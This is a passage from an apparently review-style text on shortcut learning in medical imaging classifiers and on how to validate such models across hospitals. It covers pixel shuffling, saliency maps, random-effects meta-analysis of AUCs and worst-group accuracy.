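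But it can hardly explain why the model did no better than chance. The matched test set still contained all 207 fracture images, and a model that could detect many of the fractures should have ranked them above at least the healthy hips. Badgeley and colleagues also ran the test on a hip fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the fracture-free patients were chosen at random or matched. The team had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so some shortcuts may have remained, but they would have had to predict fracture almost perfectly to produce that result.

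The Mount Sinai model's design probably made it unusually dependent on shortcuts. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the resulting 2,048 features to the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. These steps could easily have erased a thin fracture line. Gale's network, by contrast, first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai result therefore demonstrates the test well but is weak evidence about hip fracture models in general.

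A good result after matching can also be misleading, because a tester can match only on recorded variables. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched only on age and sex, as a tester with a public dataset might have to, the model would have looked sound, with an AUC of 0.76.

### Balancing the disease against the cue

A tester who suspects one particular cue can use a simpler design, a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and cue. Kina and Petersen (2026) did this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* for pneumothorax and chest drains, the shortcut from the previous section. In their training data from CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford, 75% of images with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without. Their test set had 100 images, 25 of each combination.

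They calculated two AUCs. The aligned AUC compares patients who have both a pneumothorax and a drain with patients who have neither, so relying on the drain gives the right answer. The misaligned AUC compares pneumothorax patients without a drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, so relying on the drain gives the wrong answer. A model that did not rely on drains would have similar values for both.

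An ordinary DenseNet-121 had an aligned AUC of 0.995 and a misaligned AUC of 0.226. In 77% of the misaligned pairs, it scored the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax higher than the patient with an untreated pneumothorax. Untreated pneumothoraces may be smaller and harder to see, which would lower any model's misaligned AUC, but difficulty alone could not lower it below 0.5. The network's much lower AUC means it was ranking patients by the drain or by something that accompanies it.

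The network had also learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, and both AUCs became 0.73. This correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

Two large medical image networks, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, each with only a small classifier trained on top, had misaligned AUCs of 0.568 and 0.642, against aligned AUCs of about 0.89 and 0.90. They therefore relied on drains less than the other networks tested, but still noticeably.

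The exact figures are uncertain because each AUC was calculated from only 50 images, and most of the drain labels came from another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 in a check on 60 images. Kina and Petersen used only the images that classifier was most confident about, so the drains may have been unusually easy to see. They also chose how strongly drains and disease were linked in the training data. The experiment shows that networks readily learn to use a link of that strength, but a hospital would have to run the same test on its own model to find out whether that model relies on drains.

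### Shuffling the pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a test that doesn't require the tester to suspect any particular cue. The tester randomly rearranges the pixels of every X-ray, which turns it into gray noise, and trains a new network on the noise with the original labels. The order changes each time the network sees an image, so all it can learn from is how many pixels there are of each brightness. If it still predicts the disease better than chance on shuffled test images, Ong Ly and colleagues attribute the excess to shortcuts. They subtract it from the ordinary model's internal AUC to estimate the external one:

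$$\text{AUC}_{\text{estimated}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{source}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

For MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.63. The estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 with unrounded inputs. The ordinary network's AUC on CheXpert was also 0.73.

Ong Ly and colleagues repeated this with other kinds of data. For heart traces (ECGs) and lung sounds they shuffled the order of the measurements, and for hospital discharge summaries the words and letters. These are eight of their eleven comparisons:

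| Trained on | External test | Source AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Team's own hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| ECGs | Another ECG collection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
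| Lung sounds | A Jordanian collection | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | Team's own hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all eleven comparisons, the average absolute difference from the observed AUC was about 0.05 for the estimate and about 0.17 for the uncorrected source AUC. This large improvement comes mostly from datasets where performance collapsed. For the model trained on CheXpert, which lost little performance at other hospitals, the uncorrected AUC was closer to the observed AUC in both external tests. For ECGs, the estimate wrongly indicated that the model would be almost useless elsewhere.

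The method assumes that shuffling leaves only shortcuts, which is doubtful. Fluid in or around the lungs makes an X-ray whiter, and the extra white pixels are still there after shuffling. The ECG model had to detect hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages, and shuffling a trace in time doesn't change the size of its voltages. The shuffled network may therefore have detected some real disease, which the formula subtracted as if it were a shortcut.

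Ong Ly and colleagues checked the assumption by testing the shuffled networks on shuffled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, so almost nothing these networks had learned worked elsewhere. The highest value, 0.60, was for ECGs, which fits the idea that the shuffled ECG network had learned something real. But a low value doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut. If the external hospital's software evens out the brightness of its X-rays, a network that had learned how fluid whitens the lungs would fail there too.

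The subtraction can also underestimate the external AUC. Suppose a disease pattern and a shortcut each give an AUC of 0.85 alone, and their values are independent and normally distributed among both sick and healthy patients. A model that adds them with equal weight has an internal AUC of 0.93. At a hospital where the shortcut is unrelated to the disease, the model's AUC is 0.77. If the shuffled network finds exactly the shortcut, the formula gives 0.93 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.58, far below 0.77. Real external tests also involve different patients and labels, which can lower the observed AUC toward the estimate. A close match like the one for MIMIC-CXR may therefore come partly from errors that cancel out.

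The test also misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position, such as the word "PORTABLE" at the edge of an image, unless they change the image's mix of brightnesses. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other ways to hide the disease, such as blacking out the lungs before training a pneumonia detector. The shuffled AUC is most useful as a warning about a dataset. When a network can classify scrambled lung sounds with an AUC of 0.91, a high score on the intact recordings is little evidence that a model has learned what doctors listen for.

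### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues used on their COVID-19 detectors, let a tester check whether a model's score came from the lungs or from something irrelevant, such as a marker. For many networks, including the DenseNet, the common Grad-CAM method simply divides the score among the regions of the image. If *A<sub>k</sub>*(*u*, *v*) is the strength of feature *k* at position (*u*, *v*), and *w<sub>k</sub>* is that feature's weight for a given disease, the contribution of each position is

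$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k\,A_k(u,v)$$

The logit of the model's predicted probability equals the average of *M* over all positions, plus a constant. Grad-CAM displays the positive values of *M*, so the map shows roughly where the score came from, but not what the network detected there or whether it was right.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used NIH X-rays to train a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For findings that radiologists had outlined on the Stanford X-rays, the brightest point of the DenseNet's saliency map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative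 point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

The team also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's weight on the chest by the chest's share of the image, so an evenly spread map would have a ratio of 1. For the DenseNet, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, whether or not the model had flagged a finding correctly.

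The ratio therefore did little to help spot errors. Its AUC for separating the DenseNet's correct flags from its wrong ones was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at all three (0.646, 0.607 and 0.685). Chapagai and colleagues then fitted an error detector on NIH data, with and without the ratio. Including the ratio made almost no difference at the NIH and lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023 in Hanoi. At the NIH, wrong flags had slightly more concentrated maps than correct ones at the same level of confidence, but in Hanoi the correct flags had more concentrated maps.

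This experiment tested whether maps reveal errors, which is not quite the same as whether they reveal shortcuts. A map that repeatedly highlights a corner marker is still a good reason to investigate. But a map centered on the chest doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the model may be relying on a chest drain there.

Achara and colleagues try to make the comparison more systematic by using maps from three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue, such as the patient's sex. They divide the images into regions and rank these by their typical importance to each network. They then measure how closely the tested network's ranking agrees with the cue network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. For pleural effusion and sex, this partial correlation was about 0.9 in a ResNet50 network trained on the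 unbalanced data, and it fell toward zero as the training data became more balanced.

The method can locate a cue that people can't see, but it gives only correlational evidence. It also requires enough labeled data to train a balanced network. A tester with that much data could set some aside as a balanced test set and measure the shortcut's effect on accuracy directly.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

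In a vision transformer, components called attention heads control how much information the network draws from each patch of the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of one such network and found one that often focused on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images (62%), this head gave the corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the middle of the image. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

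They then switched off the same head in a version of the network that another developer had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. If the diagnoses depended on the text, this should have changed them more often in the 123 images where the head focused on the corner. It changed 4.9% of diagnoses in those images and 5.2% in the rest (*p* = 0.340). Also switching off two other suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively (*p* = 0.532).

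Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so removing three heads isn't enough, and that only inspecting its internals can reveal the problem. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses didn't depend on the text. The network in which they found the head had been trained on everyday photographs and never on X-rays, so the head couldn't have learned to link the text to a disease. It probably responds to any small area of high contrast. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the text but reported only the effect on attention. Checking whether the diagnosis changed would have been a better test of the two explanations, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between images.

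### Strengthening or weakening the cue

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how much information about a cue a network's internal features contained and measured how its errors changed. The cue was the patient's age, and the main task was to detect pleural effusion in NIH X-rays. They added a second output that predicted age from the same features. Training this output could increase the information about age in the features or, when its effect on them was reversed, reduce it. They trained 125 networks at 25 settings.

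For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age from the features and how much the network's errors depended on age. To measure the dependence on age, they fitted separate logistic regressions of the network's decision on age for patients with and without an effusion, then averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get *s*. The odds that the network flags a patient change by a factor of about *e*<sup>10*s*</sup> per decade of age, so an *s* of 0.02 means a change of about 22%.

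If the network uses age as a shortcut, *s* should fall as the features lose information about age. The team checked this in three versions of the training data.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the probe's age error and *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | −0.22 |
| Altered to strengthen the link with age | 11 years | −0.67 |
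| Altered to remove the link | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age made errors that depended less on age. This pattern was strongest where the shortcut in the training data was strongest, as one would expect if the test works.

The experiment also confirms that a probe alone is a poor test of whether a model relies on a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. In networks trained on the balanced data, the odds of a flag changed by 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% in networks trained on the data with the strengthened link.

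The test suggested that a model of skin diseases was not using age as a shortcut for detecting acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model's features contained information about age, and the model missed acne more often in older patients. But changing the amount of age information in the model had no clear effect on this difference in missed cases (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). The difference may have had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people, although a *p*-value this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

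This test comes closer to showing cause and effect than a probe or a saliency map does, but it requires training dozens of networks, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product. It also doesn't measure how much of the model's performance depends on a shortcut, only whether one is present.

Removing a cue from a trained model's features takes less work, but the result is harder to interpret. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes this for microscope slides of stomach tissue. A simple classifier could identify a slide's hospital from its features 91% of the time, and subtracting each hospital's average features reduced this to 71%. A more thorough correction reduced it to between 57% and 59%, close to the 52% achieved by always guessing the most common hospital. Tissue classification did not improve any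 further, so the hospital information left after the subtraction was apparently harmless.

If performance falls after such a correction, the model may have lost either a shortcut or useful information that was mixed up with the cue. When Rahbar removed information about the site from brain MRI features, simple classification did not get worse, but the network became worse at outlining parts of the brain, a task for which the site can hardly be a useful shortcut.

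Scanning the same sample on several machines avoids this ambiguity. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a team that used this method to test a model that predicts changes in the gene EGFR from tissue samples. Since the tissue was identical, any difference between a sample's predictions had to come from the scanning. Training the model to produce similar features regardless of the scanner reduced the variation in its predictions across scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised its AUC from 0.738 to 0.768.

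## How should performance be tested and summarized across many hospitals?

A company that wants to sell a model to hundreds of hospitals can't test it at all of them, so it has to use results from some hospitals to predict how the model will perform at the rest. Those results need to come from hospitals whose data wasn't used to train the model, and the summary needs to report both average performance and how much performance varies between hospitals.

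### A later period, another hospital, or each hospital in turn

The easiest design to arrange is a temporal test, in which researchers train the model on patients admitted to a hospital before a certain date and test it on patients admitted there afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of hospital-acquired kidney injury that another team trained on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A random split of the 2003 data could not have revealed this. But a temporal test gives little information about other hospitals, because most of a hospital's equipment, staff and referral habits stay the same from one year to the next.

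In a geographic test, researchers train a model at some hospitals, then test it at others. The results can depend on which hospitals are used for testing. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of ovarian cancer models at 17 centers in seven countries. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centers, where 26% of the tumors were malignant, and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the other centers, where 10% were malignant. A team that tested only at the cancer centers would have overestimated how well the models performed at the other centers.

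A team with data from several hospitals can get more out of them with internal–external cross-validation, also called leave-center-out cross-validation. With ten hospitals, it works like this:

1. Set aside all the patients from hospital 1.
2. Train a model on hospitals 2 to 10, and use only those nine to choose its settings and threshold.
3. Test that model on hospital 1 and record its AUC and calibration.
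4. Repeat for each of the other hospitals, which gives ten external results.
5. Train the final model on all ten hospitals.

The ten results come from ten slightly different models, none of which is the final one, so they measure how well the training method produces a model that works at a new hospital. The final model is trained on slightly more data and should perform about as well. However, the results will overstate performance if the team tries several training methods, looks at all ten results for each, and reports only the best method.

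Few teams have used this design, although many have had the data for it. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 randomly selected studies that developed cardiovascular models on data from several centers. The median study had ten centers, but 39 of the 50 analyses ignored which center each patient came from. Wynants and colleagues also point out that, with this design, if all the centers are university hospitals in one country, good results are strong evidence about other university hospitals there, but not about family doctors or hospitals abroad.

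### Why a random split of pooled data is not enough

Researchers sometimes pool patients from many hospitals, split them at random, and present the result as evidence that the model works across hospitals. If hospital *h* contributes a share *w<sub>h</sub>* of the patients, the training distribution is a mixture:

$$P = \sum_{h=1}^{K} w_h P_h$$

A random test set comes from the same mixture as the training data, so it estimates *M<sub>P</sub>*(*f*), the model's internal performance, however many hospitals are in the pool. A new hospital has its own distribution, *P*<sub>*K*+1</sub>, which supplied no training or test data, so a pooled test can be misleading about performance there. The joint model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled patients from its two development hospitals but 0.815 at Indiana.

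Reporting a separate result for each hospital removes the pairs of patients from different hospitals that inflated the 0.931. The test is still not external, because the model trained on other patients from each of those hospitals. Wynants and colleagues therefore did not count a random split as external validation.

### Fixing the model and the labels beforehand

Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting the model to the new hospital's data before measuring its performance tests a different model. The team should therefore freeze the weights, the image processing, the method for filling in missing values and the threshold before looking at any outcomes from the test hospital.

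The threshold is the detail people most often forget. In the COVID-19 study by Yang and colleagues, imported models detected 67% of cases at Portsmouth with their original threshold and 79% with one set locally. Both figures are useful, but only the first shows how the models would perform if the hospital used them without adjustment. A team that reports results with a local threshold should also report how many labeled local cases it needed to set that threshold.

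Labels need the same care, because different definitions can look like a difference in performance. Van Calster and colleagues mention a review of 27 studies of models that predict delirium. The studies used at least ten methods of detecting it, from structured interviews to reading old charts, and some checked patients more than once a day while others checked less often. As a result, the recorded frequency of delirium varied widely. The best remedy is to write down one definition of the disease and have staff at every hospital apply it without seeing the model's predictions.

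Riley and colleagues advise that the input measurements in the test data reflect actual practice, including when they become available. If nurses at a hospital measure blood pressure carelessly, the model will have to work with those readings, so the test should use them too. A test of a model intended for use before surgery can't use inputs recorded during the operation.

### How many patients a test needs

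Small tests can produce implausible results. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, cite a test of a model that predicts death after chest surgery, in which only eight of the 155 patients had died. The AUC was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 0.99. Another test had a single event and a reported AUC of 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

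To find out how many events are enough, Collins and colleagues repeatedly sampled the records of more than two million British patients. They drew 10,000 samples of each size, with between 5 and 1,000 events per sample, and compared the results with those from the full data. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. When the event is common, the same minimum applies to patients without it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* quotes a stricter suggestion for detecting small but important changes, preferably more than 250 patients with the event and more than 250 without it.

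A rule of thumb can't suit every model, so newer methods start from the precision the researchers want. For the AUC, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, use a formula by the statistician Robert Newcombe. If *C* is the expected AUC, *n* the number of patients and φ the share who have the disease, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)\left[1 + \left(\frac{n}{2}-1\right)\left(\frac{1-C}{2-C} + \frac{C}{1+C}\right)\right]}{n^2\,\varphi(1-\varphi)}}$$

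and the 95% confidence interval is 2 × 1.96 × *SE* wide. They apply it to a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate, with an expected AUC of 0.77 and 43% of patients deteriorating. An interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate. For the NIH model at Indiana, with its 39 cases, the formula gives an interval 0.16 wide, as in the published study. Narrowing it to 0.1 would have taken about 100 cases, and because only 1% of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, that means about 9,600 X-rays.

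Estimating calibration usually requires more patients than estimating the AUC. For the same COVID-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculated that an interval of 0.3 around the calibration slope requires 949 patients, with 408 events. They also simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model to see how far its calibration curve would stray by chance. With 949 patients, the curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of risk. With 233 patients, enough to satisfy the rule of 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points.

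These calculations require guesses about the model's performance and the spread of its predictions in the new population. Riley and colleagues suggest using values from the development study and also trying others. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) builds on their formulas with a method that treats the guesses as uncertain instead of fixed.

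All these numbers apply to conclusions about one population. In a study of many hospitals, few may be large enough on their own. In the review by Wynants and colleagues, the median center had 133 patients, and about 7% of patients had the event in the median study, so a typical center might contribute nine events. Nine events are far too few to judge the model at that center, but such centers can still help estimate the model's average performance and how much it differs between hospitals.

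### An average and a spread

Suppose researchers test a model at ten hospitals and get ten different AUCs. Part of the variation is chance, because each hospital has a limited number of patients, and part of it is real. A random-effects meta-analysis separates the two. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, write the standard version as

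$$Y_i \sim N(\mu_i,\, S_i^2), \qquad \mu_i \sim N(\mu,\, \tau^2)$$

*Y<sub>i</sub>* is the result observed at hospital *i*, *S<sub>i</sub>* is its standard error, and μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the result the hospital would get with unlimited patients. These true results vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of τ. If τ is 0, the model performs equally well everywhere and all observed differences are due to chance.

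Each hospital's weight in the average is 1/(*S<sub>i</sub>*² + τ²). With τ = 0.30, a large hospital with a standard error of 0.05 gets about twice the weight of a small one with a standard error of 0.30. If the researchers wrongly assumed that τ was 0, the large hospital would get 36 times the weight of the small one, and the average would mostly describe the largest hospital.

The calculation usually works better on the logit of the AUC than on the AUC itself, because an AUC can't exceed 1 and the normal distribution has no upper limit. If a model's AUC averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the range for a new hospital would extend above 1. Snell and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, so large that chance hardly affected the results, and found that AUCs were often skewed across studies while their logits were much closer to normal. They recommend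 using the logit for the AUC, the logarithm for the ratio of expected to observed events, and no transformation for the calibration slope. However, van Klaveren and colleagues had found the original scale more suitable for the AUCs in their data.

Now suppose the ten hospitals have an average AUC of 0.80, a τ of 0.30 on the logit scale, and a standard error for the average of 0.11. The logit of 0.80 is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

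$$1.386 \pm 1.96 \times 0.11 = 1.17 \text{ to } 1.60$$

Converted back with *e<sup>x</sup>*/(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*), this is an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83. (Snell and colleagues prefer a slightly wider interval when there are few hospitals, which here would reach 0.84.)

The prediction interval for one more hospital also has to include the differences between hospitals:

$$1.386 \pm 2.306 \times \sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.11^2} = 0.65 \text{ to } 2.12$$

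That is an AUC of about 0.66 to 0.89. The multiplier is 2.306 instead of 1.96 because τ is estimated from only ten hospitals. The value 2.306 comes from a *t*-distribution with *k* − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of hospitals.

A hospital thinking of buying the model should look at the wider interval. The narrow one only shows that the researchers know the average fairly well. Testing more patients at the same hospitals would hardly help the buyer, as the same formulas show:

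| | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | 0.76–0.83 | 0.66–0.89 |
| Ten hospitals with unlimited patients | 0.77–0.83 | 0.66–0.89 |
| Forty hospitals of the original size | 0.78–0.82 | 0.68–0.88 |

Even testing a model at forty hospitals narrows the prediction interval only a little, because most of the interval's width comes from real differences in the model's performance between hospitals. The interval would be much narrower only if the model performed more consistently across them.

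The same distribution can show whether a model is good enough at nearly every site. If the lowest acceptable AUC is 0.70, the chance that a new hospital falls below it is about 6.5%. The model would meet a requirement that 90% of hospitals exceed 0.70 but not a requirement that 95% do.

*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* treats a prediction interval as an indication of how well a model generalizes, provided the interval is applied only to hospitals comparable to those in the analysis. For example, an interval calculated from ten university hospitals doesn't apply to a rural clinic.

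### A COVID-19 model in 24 groups of patients

The COVID-19 model from the earlier sections, for example, predicts death using only age, high blood pressure and heart disease. Wang and colleagues developed it early in the pandemic on patients in Wuhan. Its AUC was 0.88 in the development data and 0.83 in their own validation data. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) then tested it on 24 groups of inpatients, calculating each measure within each group before combining the results across groups.

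| Measure (ideal value) | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (1) | 0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Observed/expected deaths (1) | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope (1) | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.34–0.66 |

Back-calculating from the intervals gives a τ of about 0.32 for the logit AUC, close to the value in the invented example. The ratio of observed to expected deaths varied much more.

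The two calibration measures support different corrections. The slope's prediction interval lies entirely below 1, so the predictions are probably too extreme everywhere, and halving every patient's logit would improve them at most hospitals. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths extends far to both sides of 1. Lowering every predicted risk by a third would correct the average ratio but worsen predictions at hospitals where the model already predicts too few deaths. De Jong and colleagues conclude that individual countries or even hospitals will probably need their own intercepts.

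Part of the average error may come from an approximated intercept. Wang and colleagues did not publish the model's intercept, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it from a nomogram, a chart for working out risks by hand. A mistake in that approximation would push predictions up or down everywhere. It could partly explain the average ratio of 0.65, but not the wide range, the AUC or the slope.

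An average close to the ideal can be even more misleading. Another model in the study, by Xie and colleagues, had an average ratio of 0.96, the best of the eight models, but its prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28. It predicted far too many deaths in some places and far too few in others, and these errors canceled out in the average.

Some of the study's 27 groups were single hospitals, and others combined patients from a whole country. They ranged from 25 patients in Israel, two of whom died, to more than 25,000 in Mexico, and by the published counts only 8 groups had at least 100 deaths. The prediction interval therefore describes a new group from this mix rather than specifically a new hospital. Combining patients nationally may hide differences between hospitals in the same country, so the interval for a single hospital could well be wider.

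Models are also hard to compare because hospitals record different data. The 4C Mortality Score had a higher average AUC (0.80, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86) than Wang's model, but it needs more information about each patient, and only six groups had that information. De Jong and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a regression that included both the model and the country, and the 4C score still performed best.

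### The worst hospital and the worst group

Some researchers report a model's worst result across hospitals instead of its average, because patients at a hospital where the model fails get no benefit from its success elsewhere. But the worst of many noisy results is usually that bad partly by chance.

If a model has the same true AUC for a rare disease, 0.80, at ten hospitals, its measured AUCs will still differ by chance. When each hospital tests it on 100 sick patients and many healthy ones, the standard error formula implies that the lowest of the ten AUCs will typically be about 0.76. With only ten sick patients per hospital, the lowest will be about 0.67. Adding hospitals also lowers it, to about 0.75 with fifty hospitals and 100 sick patients at each. The worst-site AUC from a study of fifty hospitals therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study of five.

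One solution is to pull each hospital's result toward the average, moving noisier results further. In the invented example with τ = 0.30, suppose a small hospital has an observed AUC of 0.60 and a standard error *S* of 0.44 on the logit scale. Only τ²/(τ² + *S*²), or about 32%, of its distance from the average is treated as a real difference, so the best estimate of its AUC becomes about 0.75. The hospital may still have a problem, but data from more patients would be needed to tell.

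Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea to groups of patients. In the experiment by Compton and colleagues described earlier, the groups were the sick and healthy patients of each hospital. Adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%). Some networks improved simply because they had more training images. When Compton and colleagues kept the number of training images the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so replacing part of one hospital's data with data from the other was about as likely to hurt as to help, even though the test included both hospitals.

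The losses tended to be largest when the disease was much rarer in the added data. The network may have learned to treat the second hospital as a sign of health. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others. If the extra healthy images had simply lowered all the scores, accuracy should have fallen for sick patients at both hospitals and risen for healthy patients at both. The pattern suggests that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, but the cases were selected because accuracy had fallen for some group, which makes such a pattern more likely to appear.

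Some of the groups were very small. Only 0.31% of the roughly 100,000 images in the Spanish dataset showed a pneumothorax, and 10% of patients were in the test set, so about 31 test images showed one. If a network classifies half of them correctly, the confidence interval extends about 18 percentage points either way. Comparing two networks on the same images removes some of this noise, and Compton and colleagues trained each network three times, but they counted every decrease, however small. The 43% is therefore a rough figure, and the finding that adding data often failed to help is more reliable.

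### Can the best model be the worst for most patients?

Researchers usually choose the model with the best internal performance, assuming it will also perform best elsewhere. In many test datasets, models with higher internal accuracy do have higher external accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this average pattern can hide large groups of patients for whom higher internal accuracy goes with lower external accuracy.

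They trained 1,800 networks to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using four public datasets, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across the networks, internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. The team then searched for a subset of the external X-rays on which the correlation was as negative as possible. The search gives each X-ray *j* a weight *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

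$$\text{corr}\big(a_{\text{int}},\, a_{\text{ext}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(N - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here *a*<sub>int</sub> is the list of the networks' internal accuracies, *a*<sub>ext</sub>(*s*) is the list of their accuracies on the weighted X-rays, and the last term, whose strength is λ, keeps the subset close to a chosen size *N*. For comparison, the team also tried two other methods, choosing X-rays at random and choosing the ones that most networks got wrong.

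| X-rays chosen | Correlation: chosen by the search | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower had 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total. In two tests with microscope slides of possible tumors, the largest such subsets made up about 25% and 40% of the total. The lowest share, 6%, came from a test in which networks had to recognize objects in sketches.

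These shares are the source of a claim in an MIT News article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), which quotes the senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The experiment supports the weaker claim that networks with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse on those X-rays, with many exceptions (a correlation of −0.46). The correlation doesn't show that the best network came last or how much accuracy fell for those patients.

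The selection also exaggerates how many patients are affected. An X-ray that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, doesn't affect the ranking of the networks, so the search can add it to the subset without weakening the negative correlation much. Suppose all the networks agree on 50,000 X-rays, and the better networks do worse on another 5,000. The correlation for all 55,000 is still strongly negative, although the choice of network matters for only 5,000 patients.

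To guard against overfitting to particular networks, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the networks for the search, 20% to tune it and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. The result also held, though less strongly, when the networks used for the search and the final test had different designs. But the researchers did not hold back any patients, so the final correlations come from the same X-rays that the search had picked for showing a negative correlation. Networks trained on the same four datasets are also likely to make similar mistakes on those X-rays.

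It is also not certain that shortcuts are the cause. When an X-ray has the wrong label, a better network is more likely to disagree with the label and be marked wrong. A search for X-rays on which better networks score worse would therefore collect mislabeled ones. The team's comparison with the most often misclassified X-rays doesn't rule this out. When nearly all the networks fail on an X-ray, good and bad networks hardly differ in their results, so we would expect a correlation near zero whatever the reason for the failures.

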